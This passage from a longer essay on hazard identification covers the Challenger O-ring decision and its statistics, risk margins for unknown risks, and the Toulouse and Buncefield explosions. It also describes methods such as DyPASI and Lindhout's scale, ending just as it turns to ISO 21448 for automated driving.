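Inspectors first saw damage after the second flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion they would find on any recovered field joint. Nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the third flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system, which served as a hazard log.

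In February 1984, gas eroded two rings on flight 41-B, one in a field joint and the other where the nozzle joins the booster. Marshall then opened an entry that listed remedial action as "none required". Managers approved the next flight on the basis of a 0.005-inch margin. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in the laboratory.

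The leak check was making the erosion worse. Workers tested the seals by pumping air between the two rings. Because putty could hide a leaking ring at low pressure, NASA raised the pressure in stages to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger blast made holes in the putty, which later focused hot gas on the rings. The Presidential Commission lists field-joint damage on one of the eight inspected flights before the official increase and on six of the fifteen after it. Its text puts the later share at over half, but its table does not support that. Thiokol and NASA knew the leak check was linked to the erosion, but accepted this to be sure that each joint passed its test.

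Erosion exceeded the 0.090-inch limit in April 1985, on flight 51-B. A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, and the gas then eroded the backup ring. In July Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint. By Marshall's definition, the constraint held until someone had fixed the problem or shown why it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and Challenger then flew without a recorded waiver.

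The constraint was in effect a trigger point at every flight. It was weak because Mulloy imposed it, judged the evidence and waived it himself, while the two levels of management above him did not know it existed. It also covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, argued to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle, it was suspect for the field joints too. Mulloy replied that a bad ring in that nozzle had passed a weak leak check, and that the field joints already had the stronger check.

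In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol's Brian Russell requested closure, although a task force was still looking for a fix. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 Marshall's staff entered "problem is considered closed". Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, that the entry was a mistake, and that this mistake was why the constraint was missing from Challenger's readiness review. His explanation fits the dates poorly, because the main review took place on 15 January, when the system held only a note that Thiokol had asked for closure. An age limit on open entries tempts people to change an entry's status instead of running a test, because changing the status is quicker.

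### What the engineers knew about cold

Flight 51-C took off on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a backup ring. Thiokol told Marshall in February that low temperature had made such leaks more likely. Headquarters received Thiokol's eighteen-page analysis as a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

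Thiokol then tested the rubber by squeezing a ring between two plates and moving the plates apart about as fast as the joint opens. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real motor, Thiokol expected the backup ring to seal during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition and thought it had only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds.

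By the summer of 1985, Thiokol had a mechanism for joint failure, a flight consistent with it and a bench test, but no estimate of how likely a joint was to fail at a given temperature. An August briefing at NASA headquarters recommended more hot and cold tests and concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected 26°F at launch time the next morning. In a teleconference that evening, which the Presidential Commission reconstructed from testimony, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. Roger Boisjoly, their seal specialist, argued that cold rings would seal more slowly. He compared the problem to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He said he could not quantify his concern when asked to do so.

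The arguments against the recommendation had some merit. Flight 61-A had leaked soot even at 75°F. In two tests at 30°F, a ring had sealed early enough, although in a test rig rather than a real joint. NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, and Mulloy objected to creating one just before a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" at the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

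The leak at 75°F showed that cold was not the only cause of leaks, but not that cold was harmless. Boisjoly pointed out that the soot on the colder flight was blacker and covered more of the ring.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launching, though by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour. Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. While a hazard is unresolved, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses the argument. The senior officials who controlled the launch never heard about the dispute. The next morning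 the joints were at 31°F, and one in the right booster failed.

### What the earlier flights showed

During the teleconference, the managers compared the temperatures of the seven flights that had damaged field joints. These were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which show no obvious pattern. The comparison left out the flights without damage, which are needed to work out how often damage occurs at a given temperature.

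| Joint temperature at launch | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

The Commission's count of twenty warm flights includes one whose boosters sank. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or 1 in 253.

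In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis of the 23 flights. The University of Waterloo uses its introduction to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data. The statisticians used logistic regression, which relates the probability *p* of an event to another quantity, here the temperature *T*, through the odds:

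ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*

They fitted one version of the model to whether a flight had any joint damage and another to how many of its six field joints were damaged. Fitting the simpler, any-damage version to the Commission's table gives *a* = 14.45 and *b* = −0.224, so each 10°F drop in temperature multiplies the odds of damage by about nine. Under this model, the chance of some damage is 9 per cent at 75°F, 48 per cent at 65°F, 93 per cent at 53°F and over 99 per cent at 31°F.

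Most damaged joints had still held, so the statisticians then carried out a probabilistic risk assessment of complete failure. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. That is still 1 in 50, so the analysis does not support flying the same joint even in warm weather.

### How much of this is hindsight?

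The pattern depends on which damage is counted. If nozzle joints are included, ten of the nineteen warm flights also had damage. All four cold flights would then be among the damaged ones by chance about 11 per cent of the time, so the evidence for a link with temperature is weak. Thiokol had said that the field joints' backup seal was less reliable than the nozzle joints', which was a reason to examine the field joints separately, but an analyst had to know to do so.

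The leak check also complicates the comparison, because all four cold flights came after its pressure was increased. But the effect remains among the fifteen flights after the increase, where all four cold flights and two of the eleven warm ones had damage. If temperature were irrelevant, the chance that the six damaged flights would include all four cold ones is 1 in 91.

In ground tests, by contrast, Thiokol had fired eight motors with joints at 61°F or below, one of them at 40°F, without damage to any field joint. However, Thiokol fired these motors horizontally, and the Commission heard that technicians had smoothed the putty in at least some of them.

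The regression also had to extrapolate far beyond its data, from 53°F down to 31°F. A standard 95 per cent interval for the probability of some damage at 31°F runs from just under half to almost 1. An honest presentation on 27 January would have included that range and the awkward results from the ground tests. It would still have supported waiting, because even the low end of the range meant roughly even odds of damage to a seal with no dependable backup. The Presidential Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done such an analysis, although both had the flight records.

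### How erosion came to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called the longer process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. When they got an unexpected result, they analysed it, found a reason to accept it and recorded the decision as the rules required. They then used what they had accepted as the baseline for judging the next result.

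The design allowed for no erosion of the O-rings. After flight 41-B, managers accepted up to 0.090 inches. The tolerable figure rose to 0.125 inches after later tests, and reviewers began to dismiss new damage as within the experience of earlier flights.

The physicist Richard Feynman attacked the reasoning behind these limits in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect the beam to crack at all. He also pointed out that some of the data used to fit the formula that predicted erosion lay at twice the predicted value, so erosion twice as deep as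 predicted would not have been surprising.

Vaughan's explanation is weaker for the night before the launch. Marshall and Thiokol had spent two years defending flights as within their experience, and a launch at 26°F was plainly outside it, so by their own standard they should not have approved it. She answers that both organisations expected numerical arguments and did not count Boisjoly's observations as such. She is probably right about how people heard him, but his lack of numbers became a reason to launch only because the burden of proof had been reversed.

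### Estimates for the whole vehicle

The joint was one of many hazards. Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely the Shuttle was to be lost on a flight, and their answers differed by a factor of a thousand.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins, an early risk study | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
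| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax, another early risk study | 1 in 35 |
| Hamlin, looking back at the first flight | 1 in 12 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might get a mature rocket below 1 in 100, and each Shuttle had two such rockets. NASA officials answered that a crewed vehicle was different and that they relied on engineering judgement. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying that statistics "don't count for anything".

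Feynman estimated the risk from main engine faults that nobody had found yet. The engines had had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission runs each engine for about 500 seconds, so the chance of a surprise is 500 / 250,000, or 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Management's figure for the engines was 1 in 100,000.

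*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model to the Shuttle at important points in its thirty years of flight. The model included what engineers had learned from the loss of Challenger and of Columbia in 2003. The estimated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 soon afterwards. It did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

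If the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 safe returns before Challenger would have been 0.9²⁴, or about 8 per cent. Either the early crews were lucky or the estimate is somewhat high. The modellers knew which parts had failed, which may have raised their estimate. But management's figure fits the flight record much less well, since it implied only a 1 in 4,000 chance of even one loss in 25 flights.

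### Unknown and underappreciated risks

NASA's later approach was to add an allowance for risks its models leave out. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), a paper for NASA's work on a system safety handbook, groups risks that nobody knows about with risks whose importance people have misjudged. The O-rings and the foam that broke off Columbia's fuel tank and punctured its wing were both risks of the second kind.

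To measure the gap, Benjamin and colleagues reran the retrospective model with present-day probabilities for motor failure and debris strikes, as if neither accident had happened. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would then have predicted. This comparison counts only the risks that the two accidents exposed. Both versions of the model omit any hazard that never came to light, so the true factor may have been larger.

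Other programmes had similar or larger factors, about three for the early Atlas rockets and about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz. The American Delta had almost no gap. It was developed from the Thor rocket, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and its designers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

The resulting guidance expresses the allowance as a ratio *r* of unmodelled to known risk, so the total risk is the known risk multiplied by (1 + *r*).

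| Ratio *r* | Conditions (shortened) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights, with risk levelled off | All four launch systems |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety first, familiar technology | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule equal to safety | Atlas |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, new technology | Shuttle |
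| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind, technology far beyond experience | Molniya and Soyuz |

Suppose the limit for a new spacecraft is a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew, and the programme resembles the early Shuttle. With *r* = 4, the engineers must reduce the known risk to 1 in 500, because the rest of the limit is for hazards that are not in the model.

This is much better than assuming that the model is complete, but choosing a row is delicate. To use a ratio of 4, managers have to put in writing that schedule ranks at least as high as safety. Also, because the allowance is a multiple of the known risk, a team that looks carelessly and finds few hazards gets a small allowance when it needs a larger one.

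Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that a launch system's total risk falls smoothly, halving after about 40 flights, as engineers find and remove the causes of failures. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk instead changed in steps, mostly after accidents, and sometimes rose. Before flight STS-88, for example, NASA changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank so that it could stop using Freon, for environmental reasons. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and the total risk rose by about 80 per cent. Experience from flights before the change could not be used to determine whether the new method was safe.

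### Doubt about the assessment itself

Another way to allow for unknown hazards is to ask how likely the assessment is to be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suppose that an assessment claims a probability of accident per use of at most *q*L, and that the assessors are at least *p*L confident in the claim. If it is wrong, perhaps because the hazard analysis omitted something, they are sure only that the probability is no worse than some higher value *q*H. The risk on the next use is then at most

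*p*L × *q*L + (1 − *p*L) × *q*H

In their example, an aircraft has a claimed risk of 1 in a billion per flight, the assessors are 99 per cent confident, and the worst case is 1 in 1,000:

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The bound is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. Improving the claim to 1 in a trillion with the same confidence would hardly change the bound, but raising the engineers' confidence to 99.9 per cent would reduce it tenfold. Once a claim is this strong, money is better spent on checking the assessment than on strengthening the claim.

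Each safe flight makes the bad case less believable and so lowers the bound, but only slowly. Bayes' rule gives the updated confidence, but the worst case also has to change. After thousands of safe flights, a risk of 1 in 1,000 is no longer credible, and the most damaging possibility is a smaller risk that could have stayed hidden for that long. In the aircraft example, it takes about 700 safe flights to halve the bound and about 3,700 to lower it to 1 in a million. Bishop and colleagues give a case with more doubt, where a claim of 1 in 100,000 is held with 80 per cent confidence and 1,000 safe flights lower the bound only to 1 in 10,000.

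The confidence figure is hard to set because assessors have to judge their own reliability. Bishop and colleagues suggest studying how often past safety claims in an industry have turned out wrong, and by how much. If the claim for the Shuttle is management's 1 in 100,000 and the worst case is 1 in 10, a manager who was 90 per cent sure of the claim would have started with a bound of about 1 in 100, close to the engineers' estimate. After 24 safe flights, the bound would have been about 1 in 600, or about 1 in 90 for a manager who had started only 50 per cent sure.

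Even this is too favorable to the Shuttle. The calculation requires a run of flights without accidents or near misses, and the Shuttle had a near miss on its second flight, when hot gas first burned into a field-joint seal.

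## Toulouse and Buncefield: hazards known elsewhere but missing from the plants' assessments

For the accidents at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse in 2001 and a fuel depot at Buncefield, north of London, in 2005, most of the relevant evidence was in the records of earlier accidents at other sites, whereas the Shuttle's engineers had the evidence about the O-rings in their own files.

Both sites came under the European Union's Seveso Directives, which require operators with large stocks of dangerous substances to write a safety report identifying possible major accidents. Authorities use the worst cases in the report to license the site, decide how close people may build, and plan for emergencies. If the report omits a scenario, authorities will probably not consider it in those decisions.

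### Toulouse, 21 September 2001

The AZF factory made ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that is also an ingredient of explosives. Batches that did not meet specifications went to a separate warehouse until other plants could recycle them. On 21 September 2001 this warehouse exploded, killing 30 people, injuring about 10,000 and damaging 27,000 houses. Paltrinieri (2012), in *Development of Advanced Tools and Methods for the Assessment and Management*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, puts the damage at €1.5 billion to €2.5 billion.

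The safety report's worst case for the warehouse was a fire. For the factory as a whole, planners based their work on possible releases of ammonia and chlorine. The fertiliser industry's guideline excluded an explosion because clean, unconfined ammonium nitrate is hard to detonate, and even a fire seemed unlikely to set it off. But the warehouse stored rejects, which may be contaminated. The Seveso rules of the time did not explicitly cover such rejects. The EU has since put them at a risk level similar to ammonium nitrate made for explosives.

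Experts for the French courts found the most credible explanation of the Toulouse explosion to be that chlorine compounds for swimming pools, made elsewhere on the site, reached the warehouse by mistake and contaminated the ammonium nitrate. Paltrinieri lists four earlier explosions.

| Earlier explosion | Circumstances | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Oppau, Germany, 21 September 1921 | Workers used explosives to loosen a mixture of ammonium sulphate and nitrate | 450 |
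| Texas City, USA, April 1947 | Fire on a ship carrying 2,600 tonnes | Hundreds |
| Brest, France, July 1947 | Fire on a ship carrying 3,300 tonnes and flammable goods | 29 |
| Red Sea, January 1954 | Fire on a ship carrying 4,000 tonnes | None listed; the crew had left |

The Oppau plant exploded eighty years to the day before Toulouse. Large explosions seemed to have ended after the mid-1950s, with better standards and additives that stop fertiliser caking, and people in the industry took the decades without one as proof that the risk was under control. Those decades were good evidence about the risk from clean fertiliser in normal storage, but much weaker evidence about the risk from a warehouse full of rejected fertiliser.

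### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

Early on a Sunday morning, a pipeline was filling a tank at Buncefield with unleaded petrol. The tank's gauge failed, and so did an independent switch that should have stopped the flow when the petrol reached a high level. Petrol ran out of the roof vents and broke into droplets as it fell, which made it evaporate faster. A low cloud of vapour spread about 250 metres in every direction before it ignited, possibly in the fire pump house, a generator cabin or a car engine. The explosion and fires caused about £1 billion of damage and 43 minor injuries. Nobody died, but the nearby commercial buildings would have been much fuller on a weekday.

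The switch had failed because of a series of misunderstandings. According to Paltrinieri, the supplier did not make clear how it worked, and the contractor who installed it misunderstood it. A routine test then left it inactive, but the operator thought it was working. The depot's supervisors also had no access to the control system for some incoming pipelines, including the one involved, so they could not check independently whether fuel was flowing or how fast.

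The worst case in Buncefield's safety report was a large pool fire, in which spilled fuel burns on the ground. Analysts had at first considered a vapour cloud explosion, but only from the loading of road tankers. They did not know that a large petrol cloud in the open could explode violently instead of burning off as a flash fire.

Paltrinieri lists seven explosions of petrol vapour at oil depots before Buncefield: Houston (1962), Baytown (1977), Newark (1983), Naples (1985), St Herblain (1991), Jacksonville (1993) and Laem Chabang in Thailand (1999). Five began with overfilling, of a storage tank in four cases and a ship in the fifth. Lord Newton, chairman of the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, admits in a note to its *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* that the Board at first accepted the common view among British experts that the explosion was unprecedented, though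 it soon learned of earlier ones.

Overfilling was not rare either. Paltrinieri cites an estimate of one overfill in every 3,300 fillings. At that rate, a depot that fills ten tanks a week should expect one about every six years. Most spills do not explode, but analysts who had combined the two sets of figures would have had trouble dismissing the scenario as too unlikely.

The analysts could have learned from reading about Newark or Naples that the cloud could explode, but not how violently. Lord Newton called the violence at Buncefield "largely unexplained" even after the Board knew about the earlier cases. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, then sponsored a large programme of experiments and modelling. HSE's *Buncefield investigation* continues that work with a study of how the cloud spread. So a well-read analyst in 2004 could have moved the hazard only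 from unknown known to unresolved. Knowing that an explosion was possible would still have been reason enough to fit an overflow pipe, one of the measures Paltrinieri suggests, or to check the switch properly.

Two similar explosions followed within six days of each other in October 2009, at San Juan Bay in Puerto Rico and at Jaipur in India, where 11 people died. Investigators suspected overfilling in Puerto Rico. At Jaipur, petrol sprayed upwards from a valve left open. The common factor was petrol breaking into droplets in the air, so a depot that had learned from Buncefield only to avoid overfilling its tanks would have missed the Jaipur scenario.

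### Atypical scenarios

*Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters* (Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues, 2012) calls such accidents "atypical", meaning that they deviate from normal expectations and that the usual hazard identification methods missed them. The term describes the assessment more than the accident, since petrol explosions after tank overfills were already a known type of accident by 2005.

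In the thesis, Paltrinieri divides atypical scenarios into unknown unknowns and unknown knowns. Better use of existing knowledge can turn an unknown known directly into a known known. For unknown unknowns, Paltrinieri recommends precaution, preparation for crises, and attention to the ordinary failings that contribute to all kinds of accidents, such as poor supervision, unclear contracts and broken alarms.

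Paltrinieri classes both Toulouse and Buncefield as unknown knowns. This fits Buncefield well, apart from the violence of the explosion. It fits Toulouse less well, because the fertiliser industry had not forgotten that ammonium nitrate could explode. Its experts knew about four earlier disasters but thought they did not apply, because none closely resembled a warehouse with no fire in it. Three had happened on burning ships, where the cargo was confined, and in the fourth, at Oppau, somebody had used explosives. The hazard at Toulouse was closer to what Kerwin calls error, or to a closed entry in a hazard log that somebody should have reopened when rejected material began to pile up. The experts needed a reason to doubt that the warehouse met the conditions on which they had closed the question, and another reminder of Oppau would not have given them one.

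The way analysts work probably explains why even Buncefield's assessment left out the earlier accidents. Paltrinieri describes analysts who have little time to collect accident data and whose databases give few details beyond the technical causes. They tend to rely on studies of similar plants or old documents from the same plant, so an omission in one safety report can pass into the next.

### DyPASI: adding old accidents to new diagrams

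The Bologna group's remedy is DyPASI, the Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification. It builds on the bow-tie diagram, which has one critical event in the middle, such as a large leak from a tank. A fault tree on the left shows the possible causes, and an event tree on the right shows the possible consequences.

Paltrinieri first tried MIMAH, an established European method for drawing bow-tie diagrams that supplies generic trees for each type of equipment and substance. The method did not produce the accident scenario for the tank at Buncefield, and its diagram for the warehouse at Toulouse did not properly describe what had happened. Paltrinieri had to add branches by hand in both cases.

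DyPASI turns this repair into a procedure. Paltrinieri, Tugnoli and colleagues (2013), in *DyPASI Methodology*, number its steps from zero.

In step 0, the analysts draw ordinary bow-ties for the site.

In step 1, analysts search for accidents, near misses and studies that the bow-ties may have left out. They decide what they need to know, choose where to look, write queries and judge whether the results are relevant. For a Buncefield-type depot, Paltrinieri and colleagues searched the accident databases MHIDAS and ARIA, and also Google Scholar and Scopus. Their search terms included "oil depot", "atmospheric storage", "tank", "gasoline" and "liquid".

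In step 2, the analysts enter the results in a register and rank them by relevance and by severity, on a five-level scale of near miss, mishap, incident, accident and disaster. The search for petrol tanks gave the following ranking.

| Type of event | Records found | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Vapour cloud explosion | 10 | Disaster |
| Natural events | 6 | Disaster |
| Malicious intervention | 6 | Accident |
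| Fire, tank fire, explosion | 30 | Incident |
| Rupture, leak, spill, overfilling | 27 | Mishap |

Ranked by number of records, vapour cloud explosions would have come third, behind fires and leaks. Natural events rank high because of the earthquake and tsunami that destroyed the storage facility of the Sendai refinery in Japan in March 2011. An earthquake had already damaged tanks there in 1978, and records showed at least two earlier earthquakes with tsunamis in the area, so it is worth searching by place as well as by type of plant.

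The table can also mislead analysts. It lists overfilling in the bottom row as a mishap, although overfilling started the Buncefield disaster. Analysts who work down from the top will find it again as a cause of explosions only if they go on to the next step.

In step 3, the analysts reduce each important scenario to a chain of causes and consequences. They compare each link with the existing bow-tie diagram and add only the missing ones, to avoid repetition. At Buncefield, the tank overfilled, and petrol escaped through the roof vents, broke into droplets as it fell, and formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The break-up into droplets was the distinctive new link.

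Step 4 adds colour-coded safety barriers, meaning equipment or procedures that prevent an event or limit its effects. Green barriers worked in past accidents or near misses, orange ones failed at least once, and red ones are new proposals. A high-level alarm would be orange after Buncefield, and an overflow pipe would be red.

DyPASI can also help with technologies that have had few accidents of their own. For carbon capture and storage, which collects carbon dioxide and buries it, Paltrinieri and colleagues searched for incidents involving the gas itself, and found much more than they would have by searching only for accidents at capture plants. They found 62 incidents with carbon dioxide used to put out fires, 39 on American pipelines, and natural releases such as the one at Lake Nyos in Cameroon, which killed about 1,700 people in 1986.

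The demonstrations on Toulouse and Buncefield suffer from hindsight, as Leong's railway case did. Paltrinieri and colleagues list two explosions from 2009, after the accident, among the precedents for Buncefield. The other seven happened earlier, so a similar search in 2004 could plausibly have found the scenario. Toulouse is harder because a search for ammonium nitrate returns Oppau and the three ships, and the analysts must then judge whether these are relevant to a warehouse, which the industry had already got wrong. DyPASI's register would at least keep the precedents on record, and if the analysts also wrote down why they had rejected them, somebody else could object.

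Searching too widely is also a problem because, as Paltrinieri warns in the thesis, false alarms lead to mistrust. If most of the branches that DyPASI adds are irrelevant, engineers will stop reading them.

### Lindhout's scale for partly unknown risks

A search of past accidents cannot find a hazard that has left no record. Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing unknown risk*, propose a method meant to include such hazards. They start from the "scenario gap", the difference between the accidents chemical companies foresee and those that happen. The rate of major accidents in the Netherlands and Belgium has stopped falling, and they believe the gap explains a significant part of this. They do not measure how large a part, and other causes, such as ageing equipment, could also be keeping the rate up.

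More usefully, they observe that many companies treat a risk labelled "unknown" as something nobody can act on, when the companies nearly always know part of it and are neglecting that part. Lindhout and colleagues therefore replace the division into known and unknown with a five-level scale and assign an action to each level. They tried the scale on an inventory of 44 types of uncontrolled hazard, which Lindhout and Reniers had compiled from the experience of Dutch regulators.

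| Level | Example from the inventory | Entries | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Practice | Known danger still waiting on the action list | 9 | Reduce or control the risk |
| 2. Learning | Rare accident that has happened before but is not in the company's inventory | 18 | Investigate until the company can choose measures |
| 3. Intuition | Danger from loss of expertise when staff change | 9 | Observe, record and gather information |
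| 4. Mystery | Unknown design flaws | 7 | Be curious and ask open questions |
| 5. Noumenon (beyond observation) | Danger that nobody could possibly know about | 1 | Keep an open mind |

The aim is to move each hazard up the table one level at a time. For a hazard at level 4, a safety engineer might walk around the plant with a few knowledgeable and critical people. They ask each other about anything that might affect safety, and nobody may criticise or exclude a question. The engineer then compares their notes with the inventory. New subjects go to the bottom, while subjects raised before move up and get a short discussion at a regular safety meeting. The company then gathers information about them (level 3), investigates them (level 2) and puts measures in place (level 1).

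This walk resembles the search that Leong's HOT-PIE checklist is meant to prompt, but it relies on the participants' curiosity instead of a list of mechanisms. It is inexpensive, and it gives people such as the junior engineer at the flight trial a chance to speak. But if a subject moves up because people keep raising it, a rare hazard that only one person has noticed may stay at the bottom.

Lindhout and colleagues put unknown knowns at level 2, closer to practice than known unknowns at level 3. The order makes sense, because once somebody finds the record of an old accident, it provides much of the evidence. But some entries fit their levels badly. Level 2 includes dangers that a company has not considered "because of economic or strategic reasons" and those caused by cutting costs on safety-critical items. More investigation will not help much where managers already know about the danger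 and do not want to pay for the remedy.

Twenty-seven of the 44 entries are at the two best-known levels, so much of what companies call unknown risk is apparently known to somebody. But the figure counts types of problem and does not measure how often each occurs or how many accidents it causes. The method is also still a proposal. Lindhout and colleagues suggest evaluating it through pilot studies in industry but report none.

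### Why hazard identification is never finished

Lindhout and colleagues conclude that a company can never finish identifying hazards, for two reasons. First, even a complete list would soon be out of date, because equipment wears out, companies run plants beyond their design life, experienced staff leave, and new technology brings new hazards. Second, nobody can tell whether a search is complete, because a team that has overlooked something sees no more hazards to add, just like a team that has found everything. *Unknown Risk* (Lindhout, 2019), an earlier version of the argument, describes a continuous flow of dangers from the unknown towards the known.

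The argument from change is more practical, because a company can watch for change. The amount of fuel passing through Buncefield had risen before the accident, along with the number of tanker drivers and contractors on the site. A trigger point tied to throughput would have prompted a review of the safety report. At Toulouse, a trigger could have been any material arriving in the warehouse from another part of the factory.

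The argument from incompleteness is correct, but a manager cannot use it to decide when to stop searching for hazards. Someone has to sign the safety report on a particular day, and the search will be unfinished whether the study was careful or careless. The manager needs some idea of how much the search is likely to have missed.

### How much do hazard reviews miss?

Past accidents give only a rough estimate of how often hazard identification misses major hazards. Paltrinieri tested MIMAH retrospectively, applying it to two sites where accidents had already happened and checking whether it identified them. MIMAH missed both, but this is weak evidence of its usual miss rate, because Paltrinieri chose accidents that the sites' own assessments had missed. A fairer study would take every major accident over some period at sites with safety reports, and count how many appeared in the reports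 beforehand. It would still leave out overlooked hazards that have not yet caused an accident.

Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, examines how a review can go wrong. Turner, a safety consultant, broke down workshop methods such as HAZOP and FMEA into 25 steps, from defining the scope to recording the results, and looked for ways people could fail at each. Turner identified just over forty failure modes, more than half of them in the examination stage, when the team discusses the system. The most common was an incorrect diagnosis, with six entries. This was a desk study that assigned no likelihood or severity to the failures, so the counts do not show which failures cause the most hazards to be missed.

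The analysis does explain why even a careful team will probably miss something. A team repeats the steps of the examination hundreds or thousands of times as it works through a plant. Suppose it makes 1,000 judgements, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, and the chance of making none is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Halving the error rate is worthwhile, but the list would probably still be incomplete, because the team could expect 2.5 errors and would have about an 8 per cent chance of making none.

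Turner suggests small improvements at many steps. One is for hazards at the boundary between two parts of a study, which each team may assume the other has covered. When reviewing one part, the team should also consider causes that come from the neighbouring part and effects on that part, then do the same from the other side. The incoming pipeline at Buncefield lay on such a boundary, because the people responsible for the tanks did not control the flow into them.

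Turner also points out that even in the purest review, the team records only the hazards it considers credible. A team at Toulouse could have discussed an explosion in the warehouse, agreed with the industry guideline that it was not credible, and left no record of the discussion. This is Leong's silent dismissal again. Keeping a short list of rejected scenarios would prevent it and take little effort.

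Comparing two methods or two teams on the same system can be done without waiting for accidents. If team A finds 40 real hazards and team B finds 30, team A has done better, but the comparison doesn't show what share of the hazards either team found, because nobody knows how many there are.

The overlap between the lists gives a clue. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same formula works for two lists of hazards:

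*N* ≈ *A* × *B* / *M*

Here *A* and *B* are the numbers of hazards on the two lists, *M* is the number on both, and *N* is the estimated total. If 24 hazards are on both lists, the estimate is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about four remain to be found.

The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true. If both teams follow a guideline that rules out ten further hazards as incredible, the real total is 60, but the lists and the estimate stay the same, so the formula gives four missing hazards when there are fourteen. Agreement between two teams is therefore weak evidence that their lists are complete unless they have different training and use different sources.

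Language models that suggest hazards to a review team raise the same difficulty. Reviewers can sort the suggestions into useful and spurious ones, which shows how much of the team's time the model would waste. If 20 of 80 suggestions are useful, the team reads an average of four suggestions for each useful one. But this figure doesn't measure how many hazards the model has missed, and it depends on what the reviewers already believe. In 2000, for example, fertiliser experts would probably have marked an explosion in the Toulouse warehouse as spurious.

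A retrospective test is also harder to run fairly on a language model than on people. An evaluator can choose engineers who have never heard of the accident, but a model's training data may include the accident report. The model could then name the hazard from memory without being able to find a similar one in a new plant. Evaluators would do better to use unpublished accidents, or ones from after the model's training data ends.

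## ISO 21448: searching for unknown scenarios in automated driving

Searching past accidents works for petrol tanks because they have a long history, but automated driving is newer, and cars meet far more varied situations than tanks do. The car industry has therefore made the search for unrecognised hazards part of a standard, ISO 21448. As of June 2026, the current edition is *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). A separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

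### How a car can be dangerous with nothing broken

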